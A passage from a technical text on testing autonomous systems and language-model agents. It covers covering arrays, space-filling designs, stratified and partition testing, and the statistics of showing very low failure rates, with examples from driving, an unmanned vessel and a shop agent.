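| Test | Weather ($a$) | Light ($b$) | Pedestrian ($a+b$) | Road ($a+2b$) |
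|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | standing | straight |
| 2 | clear | dusk | walking | junction |
| 3 | clear | night | running | bend |
| 4 | rain | day | walking | bend |
| 5 | rain | dusk | running | straight |
| 6 | rain | night | standing | junction |
| 7 | fog | day | running | junction |
| 8 | fog | dusk | standing | bend |
| 9 | fog | night | walking | straight |

The full factorial has 81 tests. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, and nine tests cover all 54 without repeating any. No pairwise array could be shorter, because weather and light alone have nine combinations.

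The nine tests cover every pair of conditions, but not every combination of three. Fog at night appears in test 9 and a runner in fog in test 7, but no test has a runner in fog at night. The tests include 36 of the 108 possible three-factor combinations, so a failure that requires one specific combination of three has a one in three chance of appearing. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 tests.

Every pair appears equally often in this array, so it is also an orthogonal array. Dropping that condition can save tests. In *MaLT*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) show a pairwise array that covers four two-level factors in five tests, where an orthogonal array needs eight. They use the saved tests to investigate the failures that the array finds. If the system behaves the same way each time, a combination that appears in a passing test cannot be sufficient to cause a failure, so the passing tests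 narrow down the possible causes.

Covering arrays are most useful when there are many factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has $10^{20}$ combinations. Pairwise coverage needs at least $10^2 = 100$ tests, and one program achieved it with 180. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs needs at least $10^4 = 10{,}000$ tests, and in practice perhaps 20,000. For a given strength, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, but each increase in strength multiplies the number of tests by about the number of levels per factor.

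### How many factors a software failure needs

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more factors. Kuhn and colleagues used records of real faults to study how many factors failures need. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also found a similar pattern in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. NIST calls this the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most failures, progressively fewer failures need more, and almost none need more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive",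 though it adds "within reason!" and says that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

The medical figures cover only the 109 of 342 recalls that gave enough detail to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions at once are the least likely to occur in use and the hardest to diagnose, so fault databases may contain too few of them. Results were worse for Remote Agent, the system in the data that most resembles an autonomous agent, than for the others. It used hand-written knowledge to plan for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Pairwise testing detected over 80% of the correctness and convergence bugs in its planner but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

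Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. This matters for agents because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so a list of initial conditions does not cover the possible sequences.

### Whether the rule holds for learned systems

One proposed explanation for the interaction rule applies only to conventional programs. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, compares fault data with 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions in aviation software. The number of conditions per expression is distributed similarly to the number of factors per fault in untested software. If a bug sits behind a branch with two conditions, two factors are enough to reach it. A neural network's learned behaviour has no such branches, so this explanation gives no reason to expect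 the same limit. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing of deep learning still assumes that most failures come from a few interacting factors.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides a direct test, although on models that answer questions about images rather than on agents. Wan and Wang altered each image in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as swapping neighbouring keys, all at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations of one image change and one text change for every question. Running all 400 showed which questions were vulnerable, meaning that the model coped with each change alone but failed on some combination. They then checked how many of these questions a shorter suite would have found.

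With 25 tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions for two open Qwen models with seven and eight billion parameters. Random testing found 43% to 44%, and testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%. The choice of array also mattered, as the share found for one of the models ranged from 41% to 61% across 64 arrays with the same pairwise guarantee.

Pairwise coverage was therefore better than chance, but much worse than the medical recalls would suggest. The array treated the type and strength of each change as four separate factors, and many failures depended on a particular combination of all four. Covering every combination would require all 400 tests. The uniformity hypothesis also failed. Of the questions that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed on some weaker combination, so testing only at maximum strength could mislead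 a tester.

Results for driving systems are more encouraging. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which arrays of strength three found every type of fault on a list, while search and random testing sometimes missed some. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applied covering arrays to Apollo 6, an open driving system, and found that it could fail to make simple right turns. Both results show that covering arrays find real problems in autonomous vehicles, but neither establishes an upper limit on the number of factors involved in the problems that remain. Without such a limit, there is no basis for calling the tests "effectively exhaustive".

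### Spreading tests over continuous factors

When factors are continuous, a tester can avoid levels and try to leave no large part of the space empty. The best-known method is the Latin hypercube. To choose $n$ tests, the tester divides the range of every factor into $n$ equal slices and places the tests so that each slice of each factor contains exactly one. This works with any number of factors, and $n$ can be whatever the budget allows. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to a proof that it reduces the variance of estimated averages. However, the method guarantees even coverage only for each factor separately, and a randomly generated Latin hypercube often fills the space poorly.

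Two measures describe how well a set of tests fills the space. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test, as LaValle (2020), in *Dispersion definition*, puts it. If $P$ is the set of tests, $X$ is the test space and $d(x,p)$ is the distance between two points, the dispersion is

$$\delta(P) = \sup_{x \in X}\ \min_{p \in P} d(x,p).$$

Discrepancy compares the share of tests that fall in a region with the region's share of the space. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods and the dispersion of point sequences* gives the general formula, in which $N$ is the number of tests and $R$ ranges over a chosen family of regions, usually boxes aligned with the axes:

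$$D(P) = \sup_{R}\left|\frac{\text{number of tests in } R}{N} - \text{volume}(R)\right|.$$

Dispersion matters most for finding failures. If distance is the largest difference in any one factor, a suite with dispersion $\delta$ has at least one test in any failure region that contains a cube of half-width greater than $\delta$. Discrepancy matters more for estimating averages, because a low-discrepancy suite gives each part of the space about the right weight.

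Three designs, a grid and two Latin hypercubes, show how the measures differ. Each places four tests in a space of two factors that run from 0 to 1. The grid uses the values 0.25 and 0.75 for both factors, and the Latin hypercubes use 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The first hypercube places its tests on the diagonal, and the second places them at (0.125, 0.375), (0.375, 0.875), (0.625, 0.125) and (0.875, 0.625).

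| Arrangement | Values tried per factor | Dispersion | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Latin hypercube on the diagonal | 4 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Latin hypercube, spread out | 4 | 0.375 | 0.56 |

The grid has the lowest possible dispersion for four tests but the highest discrepancy of the three designs, because a box with a quarter of the area holds all four tests. It also tries only two values of each factor. The diagonal design leaves two corners empty, and spreading the tests out reduces the dispersion from 0.625 to 0.375. LaValle's *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* (2020) explains that low discrepancy implies low dispersion but not the reverse, with grids as the counterexample.

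Low-discrepancy sequences are designed to keep both measures small. One of the oldest, the Halton sequence, writes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a different base for each factor, then reverses each number's digits and puts them after the point. Base 2 gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9. With these two factors, the first test is (1/2, 1/3) and the second is (1/4, 2/3). Unlike a Latin hypercube, the sequence has no fixed length, so a tester who can run more tests can continue it.

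None of these methods overcomes the effect of dimension. *Making good grids* gives a lower bound on the dispersion of any $k$ tests in $d$ dimensions:

$$\delta(P) \ge \frac{1}{2\lfloor k^{1/d} \rfloor},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In two dimensions, 100 tests can bring the dispersion down to 0.05. In ten dimensions, the same dispersion takes ten billion. With 1,000 tests in ten dimensions, $k^{1/d}$ is just under 2 and rounds down to 1, so the dispersion is at least 0.5, which is no better than a single test at the centre. The reason is that a cube in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, and no test can be within less than half the width of two corners at once. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) describes good coverage of an entire high-dimensional space with limited tests as "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". Reducing the number of factors before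 spreading the tests therefore helps more than a better way of spreading them.

### Screening factors on an autonomous vessel

In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of factors this way while testing an unmanned boat made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. In a simulator, the boat had to find a vessel in distress. The researchers were looking for emergent failures, meaning reproducible failures that experts would not have predicted from the boat's design.

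The study began with 12 factors, including wind, waves, visibility and the distance of the vessel from its reported position. A fractional factorial experiment of 16 runs showed an effect for six of them. For example, the boat found the vessel in 75% of runs when it was at its reported position and in none when it was 5 km away. The factors' separate effects explained 93% of the variation in the results, but 12 effects fitted to 16 random results would explain about 80% on average. With so many factors in so few runs, the design also cannot fully separate the factors' own effects from interactions between pairs of factors.

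The team next tested six conditions at five levels each, using an array of 25 runs for each of two camera resolutions. The boat missed the vessel once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution one. The team then used further arrays of eight runs to explore areas where experts were unsure what would happen. The whole study took 259 tests, and would have taken 52,315 if full factorials had replaced the arrays. Haugen and colleagues say that starting from the default conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures.

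The researchers checked one of the eight-run arrays against the full factorial of 64. The boat failed in six of the eight runs and in 40 of the 64, so the array gave a fair idea of how often it fails in that area, but did not identify the other 34 failing combinations. The full design also revealed interactions among several factors, which the researchers had assumed were unimportant when they chose the arrays. They consider the method suitable for systems that are not safety-critical.

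One of the low-resolution failures shows how small a failure region can be. The team tested points around it at shorter and shorter distances. Every run succeeded when they moved the factors by 0.16% of their ranges, and every run failed at 0.08%. A suite with five levels per factor would almost never hit a region that small, and the team found this one by luck. The next section discusses how likely a suite is to miss such regions.

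### What a fixed suite does better than a search

With a fixed suite, a tester can compare agents test by test. Wan and Wang gave four models the same images and questions. One of the Qwen models was more accurate on combined changes than LLaVA, an older model. But on 141,396 combinations where all four models had handled each change alone, the Qwen model's failure rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than LLaVA's. A tester could not have found this by searching for each model's failures separately.

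The suite is also easy to repeat. Wan and Wang reran every recorded failure of the two Qwen models on a combined change, along with an equal number of passes. About 90% of the failures recurred, and fewer than 1% of the passes became failures, so chance explains little of the vulnerability they found. Testers can also rerun a counterexample from a search, but a new search may follow a different path and find something else.

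When developers update an agent, they can rerun the suite to see which tasks the agent used to complete and now fails. Results from older models can also help developers choose which tests to run first on a new one. Wan and Wang ordered the 400 combinations by how often they had caused failures in three other models on different images. Testing the first 25 found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for each Qwen model, more than any method that ignored earlier results. Collecting the complete results needed for such an ordering takes hundreds of thousands of model calls, so it is worthwhile only if the ordering will be used to test several models. However, developers who reuse a suite may come to tune their agents to it.

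Balanced designs also show which factors matter. In the half-fraction above, half of the foggy tests take place at night and half by day, so the tester can separate the effect of fog from that of darkness. If an adversarial search hit a failure in fog at night early, it would concentrate its later tests there. It would produce many counterexamples but few runs with only fog or only darkness, so the tester would need extra tests to learn what each contributes.

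### Generating tests from the requirement

Factors and levels describe the test space without reference to any requirement, so a suite can cover them well and still rarely create the situation a rule applies to. Most runs are then vacuous. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating tests from the rule itself, written in a temporal logic for runs of finite length. Under one rule, a car that starts a safe distance behind a bicycle and is later in front of it must keep a safe distance until it has passed.

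The program takes the "if" part and lists the different ways it can come true. It splits each "A or B" into three cases: only A, only B, and both. For each case, it draws a graph of the vehicles and their relations, such as "behind" or "in the same lane", and discards graphs that are impossible or duplicated. It then places the vehicles in a driving simulator and picks routes that differ as much as possible. During the run, it adjusts the speed of the other vehicles to keep them near the car. Afterwards, it checks the recording to see whether the intended situation arose.

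Saha and colleagues tested two learned driving agents on eight rules based on Virginia traffic law, plus a relaxed version of one rule. The rules could come into force in 15 physically possible ways. STADA produced 12 of them with each agent. Random traffic produced two or three, and random traffic with ten times as many vehicles produced five. STADA passed five within about a dozen simulations. A program that used a language model to write scenarios produced one or two, partly because only three of its eight scripts compiled.

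These figures count how often the rules applied, not how often the agents broke them. STADA makes each run more relevant to the requirement, but the experiment does not measure how many more violations a tester would find.

### When covering the inputs does not cover the behaviour

Two of the situations that STADA failed to produce show different limits. In one, two vehicles had to reach a junction in the same frame of the simulation, which was too unlikely to happen by chance. With the rule relaxed to allow a later frame, STADA produced the situation with both agents. The other situation involved overtaking a vehicle by using the opposite lane. STADA set up the scene and gave the car a route through that lane, but both agents stayed behind the vehicle in front. The suite therefore covered the inputs but contained no evidence about how the agents overtake.

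An agent's choices partly determine what happens in a run, so a wide range of inputs can produce a narrow range of behaviour. A suite for the shop agent might include every pair of values for product, customer mood and reason for a return. If the agent always asks for an order number that the simulated customer doesn't have, every run ends the same way and the agent never calls the refund tool. Conversely, on the Kongsberg boat, inputs that differed by a fraction of a percent produced opposite results.

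Testers can measure coverage of behaviour directly, by recording which manoeuvres a car performed or which tools an agent called. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting language-model agents, combines five coverage measures, some of behaviour, such as the share of the agent's tools used, and some of the set-up, such as the share of supported language models tested. It multiplies the five and takes the fifth root, so a suite that scores 1 on four measures and 0 on the other scores 0 overall, where an ordinary average would give 0.8. The result still depends on which measures the designers chose. Testers can avoid listing behaviours by hand if they measure coverage of a network's internal activity instead, but NIST considers it far from clear that the share of neurons activated has much to do with correctness or safety.

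A tester who finds a gap in behaviour can write new tests aimed at it. For the overtaking rule, the tester might add a slower vehicle in front, provide a longer clear stretch in the opposite lane, or use an agent trained to overtake. If none of these produces overtaking, the suite can support a claim about how the agent follows other vehicles, but the overtaking rule remains untested.

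## What a passed suite says about rare failures

If a tester draws a suite's tests at random from the operating distribution, a short formula gives the chance that all of them miss a failure. Few testers build fixed suites that way, and the formula does not hold for other suites.

### The chance that every test misses

Let $p$ be the failure probability. One random test passes with probability $1-p$. Independent probabilities multiply, so all $N$ tests pass with probability

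$$(1-p)^N.$$

If an agent fails on average once in 1,000 runs and the tester runs it 200 times, the chance of seeing no failure is $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$.

To have a probability $C$ of seeing at least one failure, the tester sets $(1-p)^N$ equal to $1-C$ and solves for the number of tests:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $C$ at 95% and $p$ at 1/1,000, $N$ is 2,995 tests. The numerator, $\ln 0.05$, is about $-3$, and the denominator is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so $N$ is about $3/p$. Rearranging this gives the rule of three: if $N$ random tests produce no failure, $3/N$ is a 95% upper limit on the failure probability. The limit is 1.5% after 200 passes and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If exactly one of the $N$ tests fails, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/N$.

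*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the failure probability were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester believed before testing.

The agent must also stay the same. If a developer repairs a failure and reruns the same 200 tests, they no longer count as 200 random draws, because the developer made the repair to pass those tests. The count has to start again with fresh tests.

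### Hand-picked tests, grids and strata

People composed the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench for the benchmark, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate $p$ of an agent that passes them all. If the tasks were random draws from a real shop's requests, the 95% upper limit would be about 2.6%. The rule comes from multiplying each random test's chance of passing, $1-p$, and a hand-picked test has no such chance. With a grid, the outcome is fixed once the tester chooses the points. If the failure region lies between them, the grid misses it every time.

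Stratified sampling keeps some of the grid's evenness while still drawing tests at random. The tester divides the operating distribution into $N$ strata of equal probability and draws one test at random from each. If $p_i$ is the failure probability within stratum $i$, the probability that no test finds a failure is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N)$. These factors average to $1-p$, where $p$ is the overall failure probability, and a product of nonnegative numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Stratifying therefore never makes a miss more likely than the $(1-p)^N$ for $N$ independent draws from the whole distribution.

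The benefit of stratified sampling depends on how large the failure region is compared with a stratum. Suppose there are 200 equally likely strata, with one test drawn from each. If the failure region exactly fills one stratum, it has probability 1/200, and stratified sampling is certain to hit it, while 200 independent tests miss it 37% of the time. If the region has probability 1/1,000 and lies inside one stratum, stratified sampling misses it 80% of the time and independent sampling 82%.

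The same limit appears when the tester wants to estimate the failure probability. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[p(1-p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - p)^2\right].$$

The variance under independent sampling has only the first term. The second term is the spread of failure rates between strata, which stratifying removes. If failures are equally common in every stratum, stratifying removes nothing. If the failure region is smaller than a stratum, stratifying reduces the variance by at most a fraction of about $Np$, which is 20% in the example with 200 tests and a failure rate of 1/1,000.

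A Latin hypercube places one test in each slice of every factor's range. With many tests, this removes nearly all the variance that comes from factors acting alone, but not the variance that comes from interactions. Suppose every value in a factor's range is equally likely and the agent fails whenever one factor is in the top 0.5% of its range. A Latin hypercube of 200 tests always finds this failure. If the agent instead fails only when two factors are both in their top 3%, six of the 200 tests have a high value of the first factor and six have a high value of the second, but the pairing is random. The hypercube misses this failure 83.1% of the time, compared with 83.5% for 200 independent tests. Many rare failures are combinations of this kind, and arranging the tests better hardly helps to find them compared with running more tests.

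### Partition testing against random testing

Software researchers argued over a similar question in the 1980s and 1990s. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into groups, called subdomains, whose members should behave alike, and takes at least one test from each. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated partition and random testing and found that random testing was nearly as good at finding failures, even though many testers considered it the worst method. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) tried other assumptions in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* and found that partition testing had little advantage unless some subdomain had a high failure rate.

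Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, showed that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse or the same, depending on where the failures lie. For example, suppose the shop agent faces 1,000 equally likely situations and fails in ten of them. The tester puts 50 situations that involve disputed refunds in one subdomain and the other 950 in a second, and can afford 20 tests. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

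| How the tester allocates 20 tests | All ten failures among the 50 disputes | All ten failures among the other 950 |
|---|---|---|
| At random over all 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 to each subdomain | 89% | 10% |
| In proportion to size: 1 and 19 | 20% | 18% |

The even split relies on a guess that disputes cause the failures. In this example, it does better on average if the tester thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that the guess is right. Allocating tests in proportion to size doesn't require the guess. Chen and Yu (1994) proved in *On the Relationship Between Partition and Random Testing* that proportional allocation is never worse than random testing, but the table shows how small the gain can be.

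These early comparisons treated the failure rate of each subdomain as known. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition Testing vs. Random Testing*, treated the rates as uncertain, which is closer to a tester's position. If the tester expects the same rate in every subdomain and the rates are independent, one test from each is on average at least as likely to find a failure as the same number of random tests. With $k$ subdomains, it can be up to $k$ times as likely. The advantage comes from not running two tests in a subdomain that turns out to have a low failure rate, so it favours many small subdomains with one test each over a few large ones.

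Despite these results, random testing still has one advantage, because a run with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure probability. If the tests sample some parts of a partition more heavily than others, the tester has to reweight the results to get such a limit, as in importance sampling.

### The size of a failure region and how often it matters

Tests spread evenly over the test space are likely to find failure regions with a large volume, but the failure probability depends on how often real use enters those regions. A region might fill 1% of the test space but occur on only one trip in 100,000. About 300 uniformly random tests would find it with 95% probability, but it would take about 300,000 tests drawn from the operating distribution. A region can also have almost no volume and still be common in real use. For example, a car's speed is exactly zero in a vanishing share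 of the test space, but cars regularly stop at red lights.

Both directions occur in practice. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing all of those would shorten the list of known faults without making the systems noticeably more reliable. On the Kongsberg boat in the previous section, the failure region may be about 0.3% wide in each of six factors, in which case it would fill about $10^{-15}$ of the test space. Haugen and colleagues would have been very unlikely to hit a region of that size if it were the only one, so the boat probably has many.

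A tester who samples from real use can still sample from the wrong part of it. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, customers took them to denser areas, and the human crash rate for that new mix of streets was more than 30% above the average. An upper limit on the crash rate calculated from the test miles would have been too low for the commercial service, even if the cars had not changed.

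### Repeats or new situations

A language-model agent may pass a test and fail the same test an hour later, so a tester with 600 runs has to choose between 600 situations and fewer situations with repeats. Suppose that 1% of situations are vulnerable and the agent fails in those half the time, for an overall failure probability of 0.5%. Compare this with an agent that fails 0.5% of the time in every situation. The chance that all 600 runs miss is:

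| Split of 600 runs | 1% of situations vulnerable | All situations equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| 600 situations, 1 run each | 5% | 5% |
| 120 situations, 5 runs each | 31% | 5% |
| 60 situations, 10 runs each | 55% | 5% |

When testing a new random situation takes no more effort than repeating an old one, repeating never improves the chance of finding a first failure, and it lowers that chance if the risk is concentrated in a few situations. After five passes in one situation, either the situation is harmless or the tester has been unlucky, and the sixth run is better used on a new situation.

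Estimates of the failure probability follow the same pattern. With $m$ situations and $r$ runs of each, the variance is

$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mr},$$

where $B$ is the variance of the failure rate between situations and $W$ is the average variance of a single run within a situation. Repeats reduce only the second term. For the agent with 1% of situations vulnerable, $B$ and $W$ are both close to 0.0025. Going from 600 situations to 60 raises the standard error from 0.29 to 0.67 percentage points, although the number of runs is the same.

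New situations often take more work than repeat runs, because someone has to write the task, fill the database and work out the correct result. If preparing a situation takes $c$ times the resources of a run, the best number of runs per situation is about $\sqrt{cW/B}$, which is five when $c$ is 25 and $B$ and $W$ are equal.

Repeated runs are also necessary when one situation matters in itself, such as a request to send money to a stranger. Sixty passes in that situation support a 95% upper confidence limit of 5% on the agent's failure rate there, but no limit for other situations. A tester who runs each of 60 random situations ten times and sees no failure cannot safely report a limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given situation, the sample size is effectively 60 and the limit is 5%. Running each of the 115 τ-bench retail tasks eight times gives 920 runs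 but covers only 115 situations.

Runs can depend on one another in subtler ways, for example when an agent keeps a memory between tasks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses reliability claims without assuming that tests are independent. In some of its scenarios, an assessor should be less confident in the software's reliability after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. A possible explanation is that an unbroken series of passes can be a sign that each result largely repeats the last, in which case a thousand passes provide little more information than one.

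### Failure rates too low to test

Running $3/p$ tests is impossible for the most critical systems. Civil aircraft must have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most $10^{-9}$. If the software only just met that requirement, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

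Engineers had hoped to avoid this by repairing each fault as it appeared, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose first six repairs had reduced its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. According to the curve, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults appear first, so each later one takes longer to find, and repairing it lowers the failure rate less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

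Systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly are an exception. If software receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 16 days of testing instead of a million years. They doubted that many real systems qualify, because slow systems usually need longer for each decision and someone has to check every answer. Some language-model agents may come closer, since a company can run many copies at once. To show fewer than one failure in a million conversations, the shop would need three million simulated conversations without a failure. That is expensive but possible, if the simulated customers behave like real ones and the judge never overlooks a failure.

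Littlewood and Strigini reached their limit by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after $t_0$ hours without failure, and found that the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another ten failure-free hours is 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of seeing another billion.

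*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the most favourable case, where no deaths occur, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than people, the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they were safer. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

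Real fleets have now reached these distances. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. That difference is far too large to be chance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had none, its rate would be only just significantly lower than the human rate. A single death would raise the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the human rate.

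These results confirm both parts of Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But Kalra and Paddock asked what could be known before release, and Waymo's fleet gathered most of its evidence afterward, while carrying passengers. Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, so the figures describe the service's overall record, not the latest version alone.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

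Zhao and colleagues object that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it before it drove. Developers have usually verified parts of the design and run simulations, and would not put a car on the road without some confidence in it. A Bayesian analysis can include that confidence, but it ordinarily needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, details of the prior that nobody can justify may determine the result.

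Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs much less. The tester states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable. When $n$ miles pass without a failure, that is the one with weight $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, the limit the tester wants to establish. Bayes' theorem then gives

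$$\Pr(\text{rate} \le p) = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a car 100 times safer. The number of miles without a death needed to reach 95% is:

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
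| 95% | none |

A tester who starts at even odds needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, and a sceptic needs more. For a tester who starts 90% sure, the distance falls by three quarters. The saving comes from the tester's initial confidence, so in the last row, a tester who is already 95% sure doesn't need to drive at all.

The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a prior confidence of 90%. Littlewood and Strigini had considered the most obvious source, a development method with a good record. If all $n$ earlier products met their goals, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of doing the same. To reach 90%, the developer needs eight earlier cars, all known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and establishing that for one of them by driving takes about 27 billion miles without a death. Evidence from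 the design is more promising. Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional methods even if the rest of the car uses machine learning. Strigini (2021), who co-wrote both papers, still warned that the task "may be very hard" even with all the evidence included.

Another approach is to claim less at a time. A million miles driven without a death can support a claim about the next 100,000 miles, but not about the next billion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment is only as large as the evidence so far can justify, and safe operation in that stage justifies a larger one. The public still bears the risk of each stage, but that risk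 is smaller than the risk of a full release on the same evidence.

Designers can also build a system so that no single component needs an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 random demands without a failure can establish that rate, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs. The shop could do the same by putting a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the refund tool to block any refund the customer has not confirmed. An engineer can check those lines exhaustively, so the shop no longer has to prove by testing that the language model never skips the confirmation.

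## Running an optimization-based search for violations

A falsifier may find a rare failure in far fewer runs than random testing, because it uses the robustness scores of earlier runs to choose the next test. It tries to minimize robustness, but it can stop at any value below zero.

### Turning an input into a list of numbers

A throttle signal can take any value at any moment of a run, but an optimizer needs a fixed list of numbers. The tester therefore chooses a few control points, the moments at which the search sets the signal's value, and a rule for filling in the rest. The signal can hold each value until the next control point, or follow straight lines or smooth curves between them. The tester also sets a lower and an upper bound for each value. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, tested a satellite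 model using four temperature signals with 16 control points each, so every test was a list of 64 numbers.

These choices also keep the inputs realistic. Lidén Eddeland (2019) points out in *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a new random pedal position at every instant would require a driver to press and release the accelerator tens of times per second.

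The run then follows a loop:

1. Propose a list of numbers within the bounds. The first few lists are usually random or spread evenly.
2. Build the input signals from the list and run the simulator.
3. Compute the robustness of the recorded output.
4. If it is negative, save the test as a counterexample and stop.
5. If the budget is used up, stop and report the test with the lowest score.
6. Otherwise, add the test and its score to the history and return to step 1.

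Lidén Eddeland gives three example runs on a version of the transmission model whose brake goes up to 500. The engine must reach 2,000 revolutions per minute within 20 seconds, so the score is its highest speed in that time minus 2,000.

| Value | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle, control point 1 | 1 | 63.1 | 0 |
| Throttle, control point 2 | 30.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Throttle, control point 3 | 69.4 | 0 | 0 |
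| Throttle, control point 4 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Throttle, control point 5 | 58.2 | 100 | 57.1 |
| Throttle, control point 6 | 100 | 36.9 | 100 |
| Throttle, control point 7 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 44.8 |
| Brake, control point 1 | 249 | 206.5 | 500 |
| Brake, control point 2 | 451.2 | 318.4 | 357.8 |
| Brake, control point 3 | 369.2 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Score | 1,717.9 | 1,263.6 | −103.9 |

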